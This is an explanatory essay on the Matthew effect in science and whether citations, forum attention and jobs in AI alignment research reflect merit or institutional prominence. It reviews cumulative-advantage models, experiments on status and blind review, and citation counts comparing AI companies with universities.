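# The Matthew effect in alignment research: do citations, forum attention and jobs follow merit or prominence?

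## What is the Matthew effect, and why ask about it in alignment research?

The Matthew effect in science is the tendency of well-known scientists to get more credit or attention than lesser-known ones for comparable work. The American sociologist Robert K. Merton named it in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew: "For unto every one that hath shall be given". AI alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, is a young field in which a few companies employ many of the best-known authors. This raises the question of whether those authors get more attention than their work merits. Merton asked a similar question about physicists and chemists, and he began his answer by explaining why scientists care about credit.

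### Recognition as pay

In *Priorities in Scientific Discoveries* (1957), Merton examined scientists' quarrels over priority, meaning who was first to make a result public. He traced these quarrels to the culture of science, which heavily emphasizes originality. In *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988), he explained the economics. Scientists who publish a finding give it away, since anyone may use it without paying, but they keep a claim to acknowledgement because whoever uses the finding owes its source a citation. Henry Oldenburg, who edited the Royal Society's *Transactions* in the seventeenth century, used this bargain to persuade secretive researchers to disclose their work openly in exchange for secure credit.

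A scientist's income, promotion, and access to equipment and staff all derive from recognition by peers, so Merton treats recognition as the basic reward in science. Very few people have an era named after them, as Newton and Darwin did. More win a Nobel Prize or have a constant or theorem named after them, and the smallest and most common form of recognition is the citation. A scientist who publishes second gets much less recognition for the same work. Merton thought that extreme pressure to be original could also lead scientists to commit fraud, hoard data and fail to acknowledge their predecessors.

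A citation that rejects a claim counts the same as one that accepts it, so a high count shows that people use a work but does not necessarily mean they agree with it. Some ideas also become so familiar that people stop citing their source, which Merton calls "obliteration by incorporation".

### The 1968 paper and its two claims

If recognition is the reward for scientific work, one can ask whether science distributes it fairly. Merton starts from a shortage of places at the top. The French Academy limited itself to forty members, and over the centuries Descartes, Molière, Rousseau and Proust all failed to get in. Merton says they occupied the "forty-first chair". The physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs and the chemist Dmitri Mendeleev were similarly left out of the Nobel Prize. Some exclusions come from poor judgement, but Merton attributes most of them to the fixed number of places. In a generation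 with many talented people, even faultless judges would have to leave out some who were as good as those they chose. The division between winners and losers then becomes fixed, because laureates keep the title for life.

Merton's evidence that credit itself is skewed came mainly from interviews that the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman had held with Nobel laureates in the United States in the early 1960s. He also used letters, diaries, notebooks, scientific papers and biographies. The laureates said repeatedly that famous scientists got too much credit and unknown ones too little. This complaint makes sense only if both did the same or nearly the same work, and Merton found two situations that come close: papers with several authors, and multiple discoveries, in which two or more groups reach the same result independently.

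One physics laureate said that on joint papers "the man who's best known gets more credit, an inordinate amount of credit". Another laureate said this hurts junior authors looking for jobs, because an employer who sees only papers written with a famous colleague wonders how much of the work was the candidate's own. But if the junior author goes on to do good independent work, readers think better of the early papers too, and the famous association becomes an asset. Some laureates tried to correct the balance by putting their juniors' names first or leaving their own off, though one admitted that people would credit him with the whole paper even if his name came last.

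To illustrate the effect in multiple discoveries, Merton relates a story a laureate told Zuckerman about a man who proposed an experiment but found nobody willing to run it. Others later ran it and won the Nobel Prize. "As it is, he's a footnote," the laureate said. Merton offers this only as an approximation to the pattern, and it is a loose one, since the prizewinners had done the experiment and the man had not. A physicist gave a clearer example. He remembered being irritated when famous people got credit for things he had also worked out, and he suspected that, now that he was famous, he was getting credit for other people's ideas.

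Merton trusted this testimony because it came from people who had benefited from the effect and had no grievance to air. But none of them counted how often credit was misallocated or by how much. The 1988 paper gives citation counts for one case. The geneticists Richard Lewontin and J. L. Hubby collaborated fully on two papers, published back to back in 1966, and alternated the order of their names. The paper with Lewontin's name first received about 525 citations, and the one with Hubby's name first received about 310. Lewontin was then much better known among the population geneticists who read them. But Hubby's paper described a method and Lewontin's gave the results of applying it, so some of the gap may reflect what readers needed. Merton's own 1968 paper is arguably a clearer example, because he later acknowledged that he had drawn so heavily on Zuckerman's material that it should have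 carried both their names.

Merton also argues that the same skew, though unfair to individuals, may help readers find important work. Scientists cannot read everything. One study found that any one chemist read about half of one percent of the articles in chemistry journals. In psychology, about half of the research reports in core journals reached one percent of psychologists or fewer. Scientists therefore look for cues about what to read, such as the author's name. An American Psychological Association study attributed 15 to 23 percent of psychologists' reading choices to this cue. If eminent scientists have mostly done important work before, choosing papers by name saves readers time. Readers also read these papers more carefully and so get more out of them, which confirms the scientists' reputations.

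Merton presented this second claim as a hypothesis, and his best data bore on it only indirectly. A survey of more than 1,300 American physicists found that, on average, 85 percent knew the work of a given Nobel laureate and 17 percent knew that of a physicist without awards. But the survey measured familiarity with a person's whole output, and a laureate's output may simply be better. Merton also gave an example of the habit going wrong. The British Association for the Advancement of Science once rejected a manuscript that was missing the name of its author, the eminent physicist Lord Rayleigh, then found merit in it after learning who had written it. Merton said almost nobody knew how often editors and referees behaved like that.

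Both claims can be true, since a famous name may help readers choose what to read while misleading them about who deserves credit. In *The Role of the Matthew Effect in Science* (2006), the philosopher Michael Strevens goes further and argues that the effect allocates credit fairly. As Heesen summarises the argument in *Academic superstars* (2016), an eminent name makes a finding more trustworthy, and the eminent scientist earns the extra credit by supplying that trust. The argument depends on the scientist's reputation being deserved, which is in doubt if earlier credit was skewed too.

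### From single papers to careers and institutions

In 1988 Merton extended his account from single acts of credit to how they add up. In cumulative advantage, an early gain raises the chance of later gains, so small differences grow. A young scientist who does well, through ability or chance, gets a place in a better laboratory, with more equipment, more free time and colleagues who hear of new results early. Their next work is then likely to be both better and better known. A scientist whom teachers judged ordinary at the same age gets less of all this, may come to believe the judgement, and may leave research before showing what they could have achieved after a slower start.

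Institutions accumulate advantage in the same way. In 1981 ten universities received about 28 percent of the $4.4 billion that the US government spent on academic research. Zuckerman found that 49 percent of the future American laureates who worked in universities did their prizewinning research at five of them, which had less than 3 percent of the country's university teachers. Merton suggested three reasons why such universities had not taken everything. Talented young people may want to get out of their mentors' shadow, a smaller university can concentrate its money on one department and outbid a richer rival in that field, and governments sometimes spread funds on purpose. He called these suggestions speculation, and nobody had yet studied them systematically in science.

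The Matthew effect, cumulative advantage and unfairness need to be kept separate, but writers on the subject often conflate them. *Dynamics of cumulative advantage and threats to equity in open science* (2022) notes that the line between the first two has become blurred, and it is easy to assume that either one is unfair.

Merton quotes a count of some nineteen million scientific articles published between 1961 and 1980. Of these, 0.3 percent had more than a hundred citations, while 58 percent of the articles that were cited at all had exactly one. The count shows how unequally citations were distributed, but not whether the most cited articles were better.

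If advantage accumulates, inequality among scientists should grow over their careers. Testing this means following the same people as they age or, as a substitute, comparing people of different ages. Paul Allison and John Stewart compared younger and older groups among about two thousand American scientists and found more inequality among the older ones, in both papers and citations. A later study that followed cohorts of chemists and biochemists found that inequality grew for papers but not for citations, a result Merton could not explain. This is a reason for caution in a debate that relies largely on citation counts.

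An advantage is unearned when someone gets more credit than their work merits, and neither inequality nor a widening gap is enough to show this. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) point out in *The Matthew effect in science funding* that a gap may widen because early success brings later success, or because differences in ability take years to show. They tried to separate the two by comparing grant applicants just above and just below a funding cutoff. Heesen shows with a mathematical model that competence and luck can produce the same highly unequal pattern of attention. In a separate preprint, Heesen distinguishes luck from prominence based on something irrelevant to the work, such as charisma or gender bias. An intermediate case is a researcher who did better work because they had better equipment. They have earned the credit for that work, even if an equally able researcher elsewhere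 never had the chance to do it.

### Alignment research and its companies

Alignment researchers study how to build AI systems that pursue the goals people intend, and how to tell when a system is pursuing something else. One approach is prosaic alignment, whose researchers assume that advanced AI will resemble today's machine-learning systems, so they train, test and analyse existing models. For instance, they use human ratings to shape a model's behaviour, or explain that behaviour through the model's internal computations, which is called mechanistic interpretability. Another approach, agent foundations, is mathematical and philosophical work on idealised agents, independent of any current model. Researchers in this field ask, for example, how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself, or under what conditions it would let people switch it off.

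Alignment researchers work in several kinds of institutions. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) collects papers from companies such as Anthropic, Google and Meta; nonprofits such as Redwood Research, FAR.AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is closely associated with agent foundations; the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley; and a government body, the UK AI Security Institute. Independent researchers, many of them supported by grants, also work in the field. This list does not show how many people each organisation employs.

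Their results appear in equally varied places. Researchers post papers on arXiv, an online archive that does not require peer review, and submit some of them to peer-reviewed machine-learning conferences. Companies publish reports on their own websites. Much discussion and some original research appear on LessWrong, a public forum where AI has long been a topic, and on the Alignment Forum, a companion site for alignment research with more restricted membership. Readers of both sites vote on posts, and the votes add up to a score called karma.

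Prominence in such a field depends on whose attention one counts. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) covers 6,442 papers from twelve machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. It describes two largely separate tracks of alignment research, one concerned with deceptive or very capable systems and the other with present harms such as social bias. Its measure of homophily, the tendency of links to stay inside a group, is 83.1 percent. An author can therefore be famous on one track and almost unknown on the other. A conference sample also misses work published only on a forum or a company's site.

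Merton's question is especially relevant to alignment research because the companies that build frontier models have several advantages at once. They employ many of the field's researchers. They control the strongest models, so outsiders must often study those models only through their inputs and outputs, or study other models whose parameters have been released. They also publish through their own channels, to an audience that already follows their products. *Cumulative advantage and citation performance of repeat authors in scholarly journals* (2022) names two mechanisms behind the Matthew effect, more favourable evaluations and greater resources, and a company's researchers could plausibly benefit from both. But greater resources also make better experiments possible. If only a company's staff can look inside its model, a paper that does so may deserve all its citations, and the inequality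 is in who had the access needed to write it.

Readers who cannot check a result have more reason to rely on its author's reputation. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes a survey of alignment papers in four sub-areas, with results consistent with its prediction that the field largely lacks institutions for independent verification. The survey's protocol requires only thirty papers, so the results are a rough indication. The link from missing checks to reliance on reputation is an inference from Merton's readers of chemistry and psychology. Working at a company can also deprive researchers of credit, because those who find something first but aren't allowed to publish it lose priority to whoever publishes next. Merton was already worried in 1988 about a return of secrecy in commercially minded science.

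## How can cumulative advantage be told apart from merit?

Suppose authors at AI companies had three times as many citations to their alignment papers as equally experienced authors elsewhere. The company authors might have written better papers, or they might have had a small early lead that grew by itself, as Merton described. Citation counts alone could not show which explanation was right, because either process can produce the same gap, as in Heesen's model.

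### How equal authors end up unequal

Suppose two authors, A and B, do equally good work and start with one citation each. Each new citation goes to one of them with a probability proportional to the citations that author already has, so the first is equally likely to go to either. If A gets it, A has two citations to B's one and gets the next with probability 2/3. The chance that A gets both of the first two new citations is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance that B gets both is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for an even split.

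After n new citations, for any n, A is equally likely to have won any number of them from 0 to n. Each order of events in which A wins k times has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, which is the product of the probabilities of its steps. There are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such orders, so the probability that A wins k times is 1/(n + 1), which does not depend on k.

In the long run, then, A's share of the citations is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100 percent. Half the time, one of the two equal authors ends up with at least 75 percent of the citations, a split of 3 to 1 or worse. One pair in five ends up at 9 to 1 or worse. If readers instead tossed a fair coin for each of a thousand citations, a 3 to 1 split would almost never happen.

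Chance affects the shares most during the first few citations. If the two authors start with ten citations each instead of one, the chance of a split of 3 to 1 or more uneven drops from 50 percent to about 2 percent. If A starts with two and B with one, A has a 75 percent chance of finishing ahead. After a few hundred citations the shares hardly move. Someone who enters the field then sees a stable ranking and may think it reflects the considered judgement of many readers, though a rerun from the same start could easily put the other author on top.

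### Price's model of a whole literature

Mathematicians call this game a Pólya urn. *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976), by the physicist and historian of science Derek de Solla Price, adapted the urn to a real literature, which has thousands of papers and keeps gaining new ones. In Pólya's urn, a failure raises the chance of further failure, which matches the second half of Merton's verse, where those who have nothing lose even what they have. Price dropped that half because he counted a paper going uncited as a non-event, not a failure.

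In Price's model, each new paper cites c earlier papers on average. The chance that a citation goes to a particular paper is proportional to k + 1, where k is the number of citations it already has. The extra 1 stands for publication itself, and without it no paper could ever get its first citation. Once the literature is large, the fraction of papers with exactly k citations is

p(k) = (1 + 1/c) × B(k + 1, 2 + 1/c)

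where B is the beta function, a standard function in mathematics. For large k, this fraction shrinks in proportion to k raised to the power −(2 + 1/c). Such a power law falls much more slowly than a bell curve, so the model predicts a "long tail" of a few papers with enormous counts.

If each paper cites one other on average, the formula for the share of papers with k citations simplifies to 4/((k + 1)(k + 2)(k + 3)). Two-thirds of papers then have no citations. About 1.5 percent have ten or more, and these hold about 32 percent of all citations, even though no paper in the model is better than another.

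Price compared the model with counts from the Science Citation Index, a database of who cites whom. The fraction of papers with k citations should fall as a power of k, and that power should be lower when the index covers a longer period, because each paper then has more citations. He expected a power of roughly six for a quarterly index, three for an annual one and close to two for a five-year one, and he found 5.3, 3.2 and 2.1. The annual figure came from a computer count of almost 1.9 million papers, and the other two from hand counts of about 6,000 each.

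Even so, Price did not think luck explained everything. He estimated that a paper needs about 14 earlier successes to attract one new citation a year, which is far too slow to explain its first few citations. He concluded that peers judge a new paper soon after it appears and give it a first pulse of citations, whose size must measure its "quality". That inference is weaker than the rest of his argument, because a well-known name or a company announcement could also enlarge the first pulse. The urn model shows how much a paper's later citations depend on that pulse.

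Citations also depend on when a paper appears. Newman (2008), in *The first-mover advantage in scientific publication*, calculated this effect in Price's model. In the simple case above, a paper published 1 percent of the way through a field's sequence of papers receives 9 citations on average, and one published halfway through receives 0.4. Newman checked the prediction on 2,407 papers about networks, mostly by physicists, from 1998 to 2008. The first tenth averaged 101 citations per paper, the second tenth 26, and the last tenth 0.08. Papers on strange matter, a topic in particle physics, showed a similar first-mover advantage over 24 years. Papers on adult neural stem cells showed none, which Newman attributes to that topic being a branch of an established field.

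If company researchers write the first papers on an alignment topic because they had a model before anyone else, those papers may collect citations for being early, regardless of who wrote them. Some of that credit is deserved, since scientists give credit for being first. But a fair comparison between companies and outsiders has to use papers from about the same time. Newman did this by measuring how far each paper's citation count was above the average for its time. On that measure, a 2006 paper with 63 citations scored slightly higher than the most cited paper in his collection, which had 2,623.

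### Why differences in quality fit the same data

The same citation patterns can arise without the urn's feedback. Suppose A and B differ in quality, and each reader cites A with some fixed probability p, regardless of what other readers have done. Suppose also that p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across many such pairs of authors. The probability of any particular order of n citations in which A receives k is again k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!. Someone with a complete, dated record of thousands of pairs could not tell whether the authors were equals whose early luck had snowballed or unequals whom readers had judged independently.

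The match is exact only for that spread of quality, but the problem arises more generally. *Scale-free identity* (2024) describes a proposal by Bernardo Huberman and Lada Adamic that explains power laws without preferential attachment, the rule that items with more links are more likely to gain new ones. In their account, items grow at different rates, and growth is multiplicative. Later network models combined the two ideas in a "fit-get-richer" rule, under which a strong latecomer can overtake an older rival.

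The best-known model of this kind for citations is by Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*. They multiply three things to get a paper's chance of a new citation: the citations it already has, a term for age that rises and then fades, and its "fitness". Adding these chances up over time gives the total a paper will ever receive:

total citations = m(e^λ − 1)

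Here λ is the paper's fitness relative to the rest of the literature, and m is the average number of references in a paper, which they set at 30. A paper with λ = 1 gets about 52 citations, one with λ = 2 about 192, and one with λ = 3 about 573. Tripling a paper's fitness therefore multiplies its citations by about eleven, so very unequal citation counts are compatible with fairly modest differences between papers.

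Wang and colleagues tested the model on papers in the *Physical Review* journals. For those published in the 1960s, they used the first five years of citations to predict a citation range for year 30, and 93.5 percent of the papers fell inside it. They also found that a model without preferential attachment works just as well for papers that will collect fewer than about nine citations in total.

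They then compared papers of similar fitness in three journals, *Cell*, *PNAS* and *Physical Review B*. The *Cell* papers were cited more in the first few years, but by year 20 the three groups had nearly converged. Some of this convergence results from the method, because the researchers had estimated fitness from the papers' citation histories. That weakens the evidence that a prestigious venue gives only a temporary lead.

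Guo and Suo (2014), in *Comment on "Quantifying Long-term Scientific Impact"*, argue that the model's solution contains a mathematical error. *Long-term Scientific Impact Revisited* (2021) finds that the model predicts long-term citations very well for two classes of papers, and notes that it has no term for the reputation of a paper's authors or journal.

Wang and colleagues define fitness as "a collective measure capturing the community's response to a work", and they say that this bypasses the question of intrinsic value. If readers prefer papers from a famous laboratory, that preference raises the papers' fitness. The model can therefore fit the data perfectly without separating merit from prominence.

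Nettasinghe, Alipourfard and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Structural Disparities in the Web of Scientific Citations*, model citations using preferential attachment, homophily (a preference for citing similar authors) and differences in group size. They report that attention is increasingly concentrated among authors at elite institutions, and that group size does not fully explain this. In their model, cumulative advantage amplifies readers' initial citation preferences. Alignment has strong homophily within each of its two research tracks, so a large, well-connected group there could gain a lead without better papers or more famous authors.

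Skewed citation counts alone can't show whether citations follow merit or prominence. To isolate the effect of prominence, researchers need cases in which it changed while the work stayed the same.

### Eight parallel markets for the same songs

We normally see only one history, so we can't check whether a hit would have been a hit again. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, got around this by running several copies of the same market. They built a website where 14,341 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers divided the rest at random into eight "worlds" and also showed them how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. All the download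 counts started at zero.

Each of the two rounds had about 1,400 people choosing independently and about 700 in each of the eight worlds. In the first round, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, people in the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded songs on top. In both rounds, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among the people who chose independently. A song's share of downloads also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were stronger with the ranked list.

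Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity in the independent group. Quality still affected success, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the songs in between could have almost any result. The researchers compare the process to an information cascade, in which people follow earlier choosers and so their choices no longer reveal their own evidence.

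Downloading a free song is much less demanding than judging a proof or an experiment, and musical taste has no right answer. The increase from the first round to the second is less certain than the basic effect, because the two rounds drew different visitors (36 percent were female in the first and 74 percent in the second).

A follow-up experiment, *Leading the Herd Astray*, inverted the songs' true popularity ranking and let 12,207 participants continue from the false ranking. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

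Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the original data in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, splitting each choice into two steps, deciding to listen and deciding to download. Other people's choices affected which songs participants listened to, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. If readers of scientific papers behave similarly, prominence mainly determines which papers they open, and an unknown author's problem is that people don't read the argument. Citing differs from downloading, though, because scientists can cite a paper they have barely read.

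Other researchers have also randomised attention, including Muchnik and colleagues with early votes on comments and Kudlow and colleagues with scientific papers. *From Quality to Visibility* (Boris Gorelik, 2026) describes the Kudlow trial, which took 3,200 articles from 64 journals and promoted a random selection of them on a recommendation network. After three years, the promoted articles had 28 percent more citations on average than the rest. Gorelik develops a service that promotes academics' work, so he has an interest in the result, but random selection makes it unlikely that the promoted articles were better to begin with.

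The same review reports a much larger gap in a study that was not randomised. Weissburg and colleagues matched AI papers shared by popular social-media accounts to papers of the same year, venue and topic that those accounts had not shared. The shared papers had two to three times the median citations. The two figures are not directly comparable because the kinds of promotion differ. People who share papers also presumably try to pick good ones, and matching on year, venue and topic does not control for that selection.

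### Older papers by newly famous authors

A scientist who becomes famous often gets more money and better colleagues, which may improve later papers but can't improve those already published. *Matthew* (Azoulay, Stuart and Wang, 2012; journal version 2014) uses this fact to isolate the effect of status. It examines US life scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large research foundation, appointed as investigators between 1984 and 2003. The appointment is a major honour and comes with a large research budget. The study measures how citations of papers these scientists had published before their appointment changed afterwards.

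The study paired each investigator's paper with one by a scientist who had won an early-career prize in the same subfield. The two papers appeared in the same journal in the same year, had the same number of authors, listed the investigator and the prizewinner in the same author position, and had very similar citation records up to the investigator's appointment. This gave 3,636 pairs. If citations to the two papers in a pair diverged after the appointment, the appointment was the likely reason.

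Citations to the matched papers did diverge, but the effect was "small and limited to a short window of time". Azoulay and colleagues found a larger difference with a more conventional comparison, which matched scientists instead of papers and looked at papers published after the appointment. The investigators' papers received about ten more citations each, or 12 percent of a comparison paper's total. Anyone who ran only that analysis could have mistaken the effect of better papers or better resources for the effect of prominence.

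The boost was larger for lesser-known scientists and for papers that appeared in less influential journals, covered new areas of science or combined several fields. Azoulay told MIT News that the honour made much more difference where people had been less sure how good the science or the scientist was. Alignment research is new, mixes several disciplines and has few independent checks, so the effect there could be larger than in the life sciences, though this is an inference from the pattern, not a measurement.

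The study has two limitations. The comparison scientists had also won prizes, so it measures the effect of a rise in status among already successful scientists, not the gap between a star and a beginner. The researchers also found a close enough match for only about half of the investigators' earlier papers.

Azoulay and colleagues also describe a study by Simcoe and Waguespack of proposals to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. Some of the task force's announcements shortened the list of authors to "et al.", more or less at random. People were less likely to download a proposal when this hid a high-status name than when it hid a low-status one. Hiding a name didn't change the proposal, so the high-status names must have drawn some of the readers.

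*The golden leap* (Doleac, Hengel and Mohnen, 2025) found a larger effect on older papers among 3,897 economists who had published in one of the discipline's five most prestigious journals. Around the time of an author's first such article, each of their earlier papers began to receive one to three more citations a year. Those earlier papers had averaged between 56 and 60 citations in total.

The estimate assumes that citations would otherwise have followed their earlier trend. A major article may also make an author's earlier work more useful, for example by building on it, in which case some of the new citations are deserved. Doleac and colleagues say they measure the effect of publishing a high-impact paper, not of the journal's name alone.

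When a man and a woman wrote the prestigious article together, the woman's earlier papers gained considerably more citations than the man's. The difference disappeared where other economists probably knew the earlier work already, for instance because the new article cited it. The researchers conclude that the article drew attention to good work by women that readers had overlooked. Part of a Matthew effect can therefore move credit closer to merit. If an alignment researcher joined a well-known company and citations to their older papers rose, it would be hard to tell without further evidence whether those papers had been cited too little before or too much afterwards.

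### Applicants on either side of a cutoff

Funding decisions offer another way to hold quality constant. Bol and colleagues studied a Dutch grant programme for recent PhD graduates, in which committees scored the applicants and everyone above a fixed cutoff got a grant. Applicants nearest the cutoff had almost identical scores, so which side they landed on was close to chance.

Of the narrow winners, 26 percent later won a mid-career grant, compared with 10 percent of the narrow losers. Over eight years, the winners received more than twice as much research funding as the losers, a difference of about €180,000, not counting the first grant. After 10 to 16 years, 28 percent of the winners were full professors, compared with 19 percent of the losers. Applicants who were next to each other in rank but on the same side of the funding cutoff showed no such differences, so a small gap in ability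 is unlikely to explain the winners' advantage.

The early grant did not visibly improve the winners' research, since their publications and citations showed no jump at the cutoff. The grant may have impressed later committees, or the winners may have had more time to write a good second proposal. The data cannot separate these explanations.

Part of the gap arose because only 40 percent of the losers applied for the mid-career grant, against 59 percent of the winners. Most of the losers who did not apply had neither left academia nor moved abroad. If the losers had applied as often as the winners, and succeeded at the same rate as the losers who did apply, about 15 percent of them would have won instead of 10, which would close roughly a third of the gap. A study that counted only successful applicants would miss this, and any study of alignment careers that began with people who already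 had jobs would have the same problem.

The effect is large, but it concerns money and careers, whereas the small effect that Azoulay and colleagues found concerns citations. The two results are compatible. A committee that gives out a few grants has to rank people, often with their past awards in front of it, and each decision is worth hundreds of thousands of euros, but a scientist can add another reference with almost no effort. Prominence may therefore matter more for jobs and grants in alignment than for citations, though nobody has compared them in that field.

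### Changing or hiding the name

The most direct test is to show people the same manuscript under different names. In *Nobel and novice*, Huber and colleagues (2022) did this with a finance paper co-written by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher. Huber's team invited more than 3,300 researchers to review it, and over 500 did. Some saw only Smith's name, some saw only Inoua's, and some saw no name.

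Twenty-three percent of reviewers who saw the laureate's name recommended rejection, compared with 48 percent of those who saw no name and 65 percent of those who saw the novice's. These figures cover only reviewers who had accepted an invitation that named no author, because a famous name in the invitation might have attracted friendlier reviewers.

This is by far the largest effect of a name in these studies, and it comes from a single manuscript and an extreme contrast between names. Strevens's argument that a good reputation is evidence also applies here. But the paper was equally sound in all three cases, so at least two of the three groups of reviewers misjudged it on average.

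Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review*, ran an experiment on 500 submissions to a computer science conference on web search and data mining. Each paper had two reviewers who could see who had written it and two who could not. The researchers could then test whether reviewers who knew who had written a paper rated papers by well-known authors higher than the other reviewers' scores would predict.

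Letting reviewers see the authors' names multiplied the odds of a favourable review by 1.63 for papers with a famous author, 1.58 for papers from top universities, and 2.10 for papers from top technology companies. The last of these increases would raise a 50 percent chance of a favourable review to 68 percent. Reviewers who could see the names were also more eager to review papers from top universities and companies.

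This is the evidence closest to alignment, since it concerns technology companies and a neighbouring field. But two blinded reviewers are only a rough guide to quality, so some of the company advantage may reflect real strengths they missed. The evidence also comes from one conference in one year, and a favourable review leads only indirectly to citations or a job.

### What it would take to run these tests in alignment

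None of these studies is about alignment research, but most of their designs would carry over. For example, researchers regularly move from universities and nonprofits to AI companies, and a move cannot improve the papers they have already published. Companies probably hire people whose work is just starting to attract notice, so a study would have to match papers on their recent citation trends, as Azoulay and colleagues did. It would also have fewer researchers than Azoulay and colleagues, who began with 424 appointed scientists and still lost half the papers because they had no match.

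Blind review would be harder to arrange, because experiments inside an unreleased model reveal roughly where a paper was written, and many reviewers will have seen the preprint. Holding a paper constant can show whether its authors got too much credit for it, but not whether outsiders with the same access to the model would also have written it.

| Design | Study | What it holds constant | Data needed in alignment |
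|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel groups of readers | Salganik and colleagues | The works and their starting counts | A set of little-known papers or posts, shown to separate random groups with and without vote or citation counts |
| Random promotion | Kudlow and colleagues | Average quality of promoted and unpromoted papers | A newsletter or recommendation service willing to pick some papers at random, and later citations to all of them |
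| Older papers after a rise in status | Azoulay and colleagues; Doleac and colleagues | The text of each paper | Dates on which researchers joined a company or won a prize, yearly citations to their earlier papers, and matched papers by others |
| Names hidden by accident | Simcoe and Waguespack | The document | Download records from a site or mailing list that cuts off long author lists |
| Cutoff in a competition | Bol and colleagues | Applicants' scores near the line | Scores of accepted and rejected applicants to a fellowship or grant, with their later applications, papers and jobs |
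| One manuscript, different names | Huber and colleagues | The manuscript | An unpublished paper by a company researcher and an unknown co-author, who both agree to the experiment |
| Named and blind review side by side | Tomkins and colleagues | Each submission | Both kinds of review scores for the same alignment papers, and reviewers' guesses about who wrote them |

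## Do papers from AI companies receive a disproportionate share of citations?

Papers from AI companies receive a disproportionate share of citations in generative AI as a whole. In the comparison closest to alignment research, five companies wrote about 30 percent of the papers from 2020 to early 2025 and received about 60 percent of the citations. On safety papers alone, three of those companies outrank every university in the comparison. These figures are raw counts, and nobody appears to have applied the study designs from the previous section to alignment papers, so the causes of the gap are much less clear than its size.

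### Five companies and six universities

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, collected 9,439 papers on generative AI. Each had at least one author at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft or OpenAI, or at one of six US universities. They identified 1,178 of the papers as safety and reliability research by running a keyword search and then using an OpenAI model to screen titles and abstracts. This category is broader than alignment because it also includes privacy, policy, social bias and model testing.

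AI papers often have many authors from several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues used fractional counting, which divides a paper and its citations among institutions by their share of its authors. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI is credited with half the paper and half its citations. They excluded shares belonging to authors at institutions outside the study, which left the equivalent of 5,105 papers. The method counts every author equally, whether they led the work or helped with it.

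| Institution | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
| Meta | 64 | 12,584 | 196 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
| Microsoft | 369 | 11,973 | 32 |
| University of Washington | 433 | 13,010 | 30 |
| Stanford | 828 | 19,701 | 24 |
| UC Berkeley | 421 | 9,705 | 23 |
| MIT | 607 | 12,276 | 20 |
| Carnegie Mellon | 878 | 17,030 | 19 |
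| New York University | 411 | 7,136 | 17 |
| **All five companies** | **1,527** | **119,845** | **78** |
| **All six universities** | **3,578** | **78,858** | **22** |

The companies wrote 1,527 of the 5,105 papers, or 30 percent, and received 119,845 of the 198,703 citations, or 60 percent. Their papers averaged 78 citations, compared with 22 for university papers. These figures cover all generative AI research, not just safety.

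The companies also differ greatly from one another. Google DeepMind alone has 58 percent of their citations. Microsoft's papers average about as many citations as the University of Washington's, while OpenAI's average almost nine times as many as Microsoft's. Rich and famous technology companies therefore do not all get the same advantage in citations, and any explanation of the gap has to account for Microsoft's average as well as OpenAI's.

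Strauss and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations for safety research than any of the six universities. Anthropic's papers of all kinds drew 8,127 citations in total, so each university's safety papers must have drawn fewer than that. Five of the six universities have more citations than Anthropic across generative AI as a whole, so Anthropic's lead over those five is specific to safety.

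The companies wrote fewer safety papers than the universities. After fractional counting, they wrote 255, or 37 percent of the total, and the universities wrote 438. The study lists these beside 1,272 company papers and 3,140 university papers labelled "all generative AI". The two sets appear not to overlap, since they add up exactly to the totals of 1,527 and 3,578. Google DeepMind was the only company that published more safety papers than every university. Most of the companies' safety citations went to papers on alignment and on testing, while ethics and bias made up a far larger share of the universities' safety citations.

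### What topic does not explain, and what the data miss

Strauss and colleagues tested whether companies lead only because they work on popular topics. They used a logistic regression to estimate how a paper's odds of being among the 1 percent most cited varied with its type of institution, its safety category, if it had one, and the combination of the two. With topic held constant, a company paper had around a 9 percent chance of reaching the top 1 percent, compared with 1 to 2 percent or less for a university paper. They describe this as a 4.5-fold increase in the odds.

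The categories are very broad, though. All of alignment is one category, so a paper on training chatbots with human ratings counts as the same topic as a theorem about idealised agents. The regression also doesn't control for year of publication. A company paper from 2020 has had years longer to collect citations than a university paper from 2024, and it may have the first-mover advantage that Newman found in other fields. Computing power, access to models and the number of authors are also missing from the regression. The AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), a summary by the same researchers, adds that they did not separate fundamental from applied research.

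The data also have faults. OpenAlex, the database that supplied most of the papers, had none from Anthropic, so Strauss and colleagues collected papers and research posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites and looked up missing citation counts by title on Google Scholar. They did not collect from Meta's website, so they probably undercounted Meta's research. When they could not find a paper's citation count, they entered it in the regression as zero.

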